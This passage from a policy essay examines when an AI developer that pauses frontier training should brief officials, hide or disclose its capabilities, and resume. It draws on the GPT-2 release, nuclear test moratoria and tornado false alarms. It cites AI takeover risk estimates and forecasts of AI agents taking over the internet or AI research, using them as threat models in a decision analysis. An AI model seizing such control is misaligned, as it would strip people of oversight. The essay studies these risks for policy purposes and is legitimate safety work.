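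The warning had come from Amazon, and the administration was already fighting Anthropic, so this was not a clear case of a government punishing honesty. Two weeks later, Anthropic's rival OpenAI also faced a restriction, though a milder one, when it limited its launch of GPT-5.6. By then more than 100 companies and institutions were regaining access to Mythos 5, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

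Dean Ball speculated at the time that people who fear AI might welcome the order, because it could slow development. The order probably slowed development very little, since it lasted only 18 days and nobody had to stop training.

A developer that has already paused is an even easier target. Officials can ban the model it has shelved, tell voters they have acted, and leave other developers unregulated. To make it harder for officials to single it out, the developer should ask an independent evaluator to run the same tests on rivals' public models, and bring those results to the first briefing. The rule it proposes should name a capability rather than a company or product.

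### When the warning helps rivals

Rivals may push harder once they know a more capable model exists. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* lists this among the dangers that a developer's own models create. Rivals may also learn which approach to try. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company kept the model's full reasoning and training method secret, but it showed that results improved with more training and more thinking time. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model in November, then published a full model and its method in January 2025. DeepSeek had worked on related methods before o1 appeared, so outsiders can't tell how much time it saved by knowing the approach worked.

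Silence can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb. An unexplained pause by the leading AI company would be at least as conspicuous. If the company instead explained that it had stopped just short of automating AI research, rivals would learn that the goal was close.

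While the leader is paused, its rivals determine when more dangerous models arrive. A demonstration that shortened a six-month lead by two months would more than cancel the 1.8 months of expected delay in the earlier six-month example. But it would barely shorten the lead if rivals already knew what it revealed. They often do in 2026, as METR has published an estimate of Anthropic's acceleration and several companies report similar progress. A developer should check what is already public before deciding how much to hide.

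Staff may leak more than any briefing does. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* points out that employees can remember research ideas, though not a model's weights. During a pause, capabilities researchers have less to do and rivals will try to hire them. Restrictions can also drive researchers away. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, thought the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home. Early signs of a leak include resignations and rivals' papers and job advertisements on the same research. Offering researchers interesting safety work would probably keep more of them than a nondisclosure agreement would.

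### GPT-2 and the cost of a false alarm

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), over ten times as many as its predecessor. The company said it was withholding the model over "concerns about malicious applications" as an "experiment in responsible disclosure" (quoted in Shibuya 2022, *GPT-2*). According to Shibuya, this made people wonder how powerful the model must be.

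OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own copy that August, built with about $50,000 worth of computing. No disaster followed even once anyone could use the full model, so the delay was not what prevented one. OpenAI had said in February that it was unsure whether withholding the full model was right, but people mostly remembered the phrase "too dangerous to release".

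It is hard to tell whether the false alarm over GPT-2 made later warnings less credible. Officials did not ignore Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview in April 2026, but Anthropic could point to security flaws, whereas OpenAI had mostly described what people might do with GPT-2. A past false alarm seems to matter less when the next warning includes evidence that others can check.

Critics have plenty of other material to cite. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) accuses the industry of "criti-hype", or advertising a technology by exaggerating its dangers. Its examples of failed predictions range from Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam to Elon Musk's forecast of people on Mars. A careful company thus loses credibility because of other people's exaggerations. Jones also wrote in October that there was no evidence of AI improving itself. METR published some evidence of this four weeks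 later.

In November Axios reported a warning much like the one about GPT-2. Citing more than two dozen sources, it said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful models can be safely released, according to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026). The employees may be right, but a leak like this makes the public somewhat less patient with such warnings without giving officials a test they can repeat.

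About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and research gives mixed evidence on how patient people are with them. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes kill and injure more people in places with more false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found in a survey of residents of the southeastern states that their impressions of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate, and that those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Officials who hear from AI companies every month may keep a more accurate count of false alarms than these residents did.

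A year without visible harm should weaken belief in a developer's warning more if the developer had said harm was likely by then. Suppose a warning has raised an official's belief in a serious danger to 32%, as in the earlier example. If the company said that a real danger would have a 30% chance of causing visible harm within a year, a year without harm lowers that belief only to about 25%. If it said 90%, the belief falls below 5%. Amodei's forecast that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet extends to September 2027. If that month passes without a takeover, critics will remember the date but overlook that he said only "could". A developer should put a probability on its forecast and state in advance which results would make it withdraw the warning.

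### When the lead runs out first

No AI company has yet given up its lead in a pause and gained nothing, but the nuclear powers have had a similar experience. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, without inspections, while they negotiated a treaty. In September 1961, with no treaty in place, the Soviet Union began a long series of tests that it had prepared in secret. President Kennedy said the next year that the United States would never again offer an uninspected moratorium. Yet the three countries signed a partial test ban in 1963, so the collapse of a pause doesn't have to end efforts to reach an agreement.

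In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks halting AI progress and resuming later in a worse position would be a "blunder". He still expects governments to try pacing soon, because fast progress or repeated incidents will frighten them, and warns that they will choose a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one. A developer whose pause is running out can still leave governments tested evidence and a usable draft.

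### Telling progress from polite interest

Officials can praise a briefing, ask for another and do nothing for six months. Those who act on it have to spend time or money, or argue with someone, and outsiders can often see them doing so.

| Sign of real work | Example from the June 2026 restrictions | Polite interest |
|---|---|---|
| An agency runs its own test | CAISI tested Anthropic's new safeguards before the company used them | Officials watch the company's demonstration |
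| A named official owns a draft | Lutnick set out the terms in a letter | Someone promises to follow up |
| Officials ask a rival to do the same | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at their request | They question only the company that came to them |
| The government assigns staff or money | Commerce officials worked with Anthropic for two weeks | A working group has no budget |

Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* describes CAISI's test and quotes Lutnick on the two weeks of work. All four signs were present in June, so the government was plainly serious about releases and safeguards, but none of this work would have slowed training. A developer should therefore ask what each test or draft is for before counting it as progress. Even real work by officials may not produce a lasting rule. Christopher Padilla, a former export-control official, welcomed the end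 of the restrictions but thought they showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

A draft should also include a penalty. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators are effective only because the government can punish banks. By that standard, the White House accord is still far from a rule, since a company that misses its deadlines breaks no law.

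### A six-month pause with four checkpoints

Suppose a developer with a 26-week lead pauses and asks the government to make every frontier company wait 90 days between model generations. It briefed officials beforehand and has a draft of the rule ready. Its rivals keep going, and the developer would need six weeks to get training back to full speed, making no progress during those weeks.

| Week | Lead left | Lead if it resumes now | What should have happened |
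|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 weeks | 18 weeks | An agency has the evidence and access to the model, and a named official is handling the reply |
| 8 | 18 weeks | 12 weeks | The agency has run its own test, and someone in government is working on a draft |
| 16 | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | Officials have asked the closest rivals to accept the same limit, and the draft has staff and a date |
| 24 | 2 weeks | 4 weeks behind | A measure binds those rivals, or will within weeks |

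At week 2 the developer should nearly always keep trying, because ending the pause that soon would convince many people it was a stunt. If the first agency won't take the evidence, the developer can try another agency, legislators or an allied government. Going public this early would keep officials from asking basic questions in private, so it makes sense only if the story has already leaked.

By week 8, the developer can learn a lot about how serious the government is from whether an agency has tested the model. Suppose the developer began with a 30% belief that the government was serious, and assumed that a serious government would have run a test by then 70% of the time, compared with 15% for one that was only being polite. A test raises the developer's belief to 67%, and the lack of one lowers it to 13%. If there has been no test, the developer should publish its evaluator's report without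 the dangerous details. If the agency tested the model and could not confirm the danger, the developer should say so, withdraw the request and resume. That would be embarrassing, but much less damaging than having officials discover the error later.

The week 16 decision is the hardest, because it is the last checkpoint at which the developer can resume and stay ahead. If officials have a draft but find the 90-day wait too broad, the developer can narrow the request, for example to outside testing with a power to block training after a bad result, but it should not leave out a close rival. If there is no draft and nobody has approached the rivals, the developer should resume, provided its models meet its own safety standard. It can keep briefing officials while it trains.

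Greenblatt's risk estimates show how good the odds must be to justify waiting. As *The current bottleneck is political will* reports them, he puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D, which is roughly today's conditions, compared with 7% under the strong international agreement of Plan A. Suppose, for illustration, that resuming with a useful lead would bring the risk to 20%, while waiting in vain would leave it at 45%. Waiting is then better only if the chance of an agreement is above

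(45 − 20) / (45 − 7) ≈ 66%.

Resuming helps less once the lead has nearly gone. If resuming would lower the risk only to 40%, the chance of success needed to justify waiting falls to about 13%. The developer therefore needs much better odds to justify waiting at week 16 than at week 24, when little of its lead remains.

By week 24, the developer should stay paused if a measure that binds its rivals is only weeks away. Otherwise it must resume or let them overtake it. If it has not fixed the faults that led it to pause, it should put everything into safety instead, because a rival catching up does not make its next model any safer. It should do this quickly because, according to *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a company six months behind may have only a few months left to influence the leaders before their AI systems take over the research. One commenter on the plan added that the company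 should spend its remaining assets on safety research or lobbying rather than simply shut down.

### Whether to fix the resumption rule in advance

The developer could announce an end date before the pause begins. An end date limits the cost, so the board is more likely to approve the pause and investors are more likely to tolerate it. It also protects executives from wishful thinking. After giving up 16 weeks, they will be tempted to give officials one more month, and then another.

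If the company announces when its pause will end, officials can wait for that date. An administration that fears falling behind China wants the company to resume, so it can get what it wants by doing nothing. Rivals can also plan around the date. The company gives up less in a short pause with a known end, so the pause is weaker evidence that it is sincere.

Anthropic's scaling policy already contains a rule of this kind, since its promise to delay lapses when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Officials who dislike the delay can simply let a competitor catch up. The training delay Anthropic announced in November 2026 will last until at least January but has no fixed end date, so officials have less to gain by waiting, though the company also asked them for nothing in exchange.

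The developer would do better to make each extension depend on what officials do. It could promise an eight-week pause, extend it to 16 weeks if an agency has run its own test, and extend it to 24 if officials have produced a draft and approached the rivals. This gives officials who want a slowdown a reason to hurry. It does little to persuade those who want fast development, so the developer should also promise to publish its evidence if officials miss a step.

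The company could keep the final date private by leaving it with the independent evaluator in a sealed document. Officials who did not know the date could not stall until it passed, and the evaluator could later confirm that the company had kept to it. But a company with public shareholders may have to disclose such a plan, and a leak would make the company look manipulative.

The rule should state that the developer will not resume until an outside evaluator finds the faults fixed, even if a rival overtakes the developer. Setting a date for resuming is not enough, because the faults may remain when it arrives. Few boards would agree to this condition, but without it the rule protects only the company's position.
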